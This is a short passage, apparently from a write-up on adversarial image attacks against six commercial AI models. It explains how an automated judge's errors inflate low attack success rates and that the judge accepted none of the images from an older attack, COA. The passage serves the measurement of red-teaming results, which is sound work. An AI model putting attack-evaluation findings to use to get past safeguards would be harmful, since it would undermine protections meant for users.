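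Judges also make mistakes, which distort low success rates most. If a judge is wrong about 5 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures, a true rate of 90 percent appears as 86 percent, but a true rate of 5 percent appears as 9.5 percent. Wang, Ma and colleagues' judge seems to do better than this on plain failures, since it accepted none of the pictures from COA, an older attack, on any of the six commercial models. Descriptions that mix the original picture with the target are harder to judge, and only a comparison with human ratings would show how often it gets those wrong.
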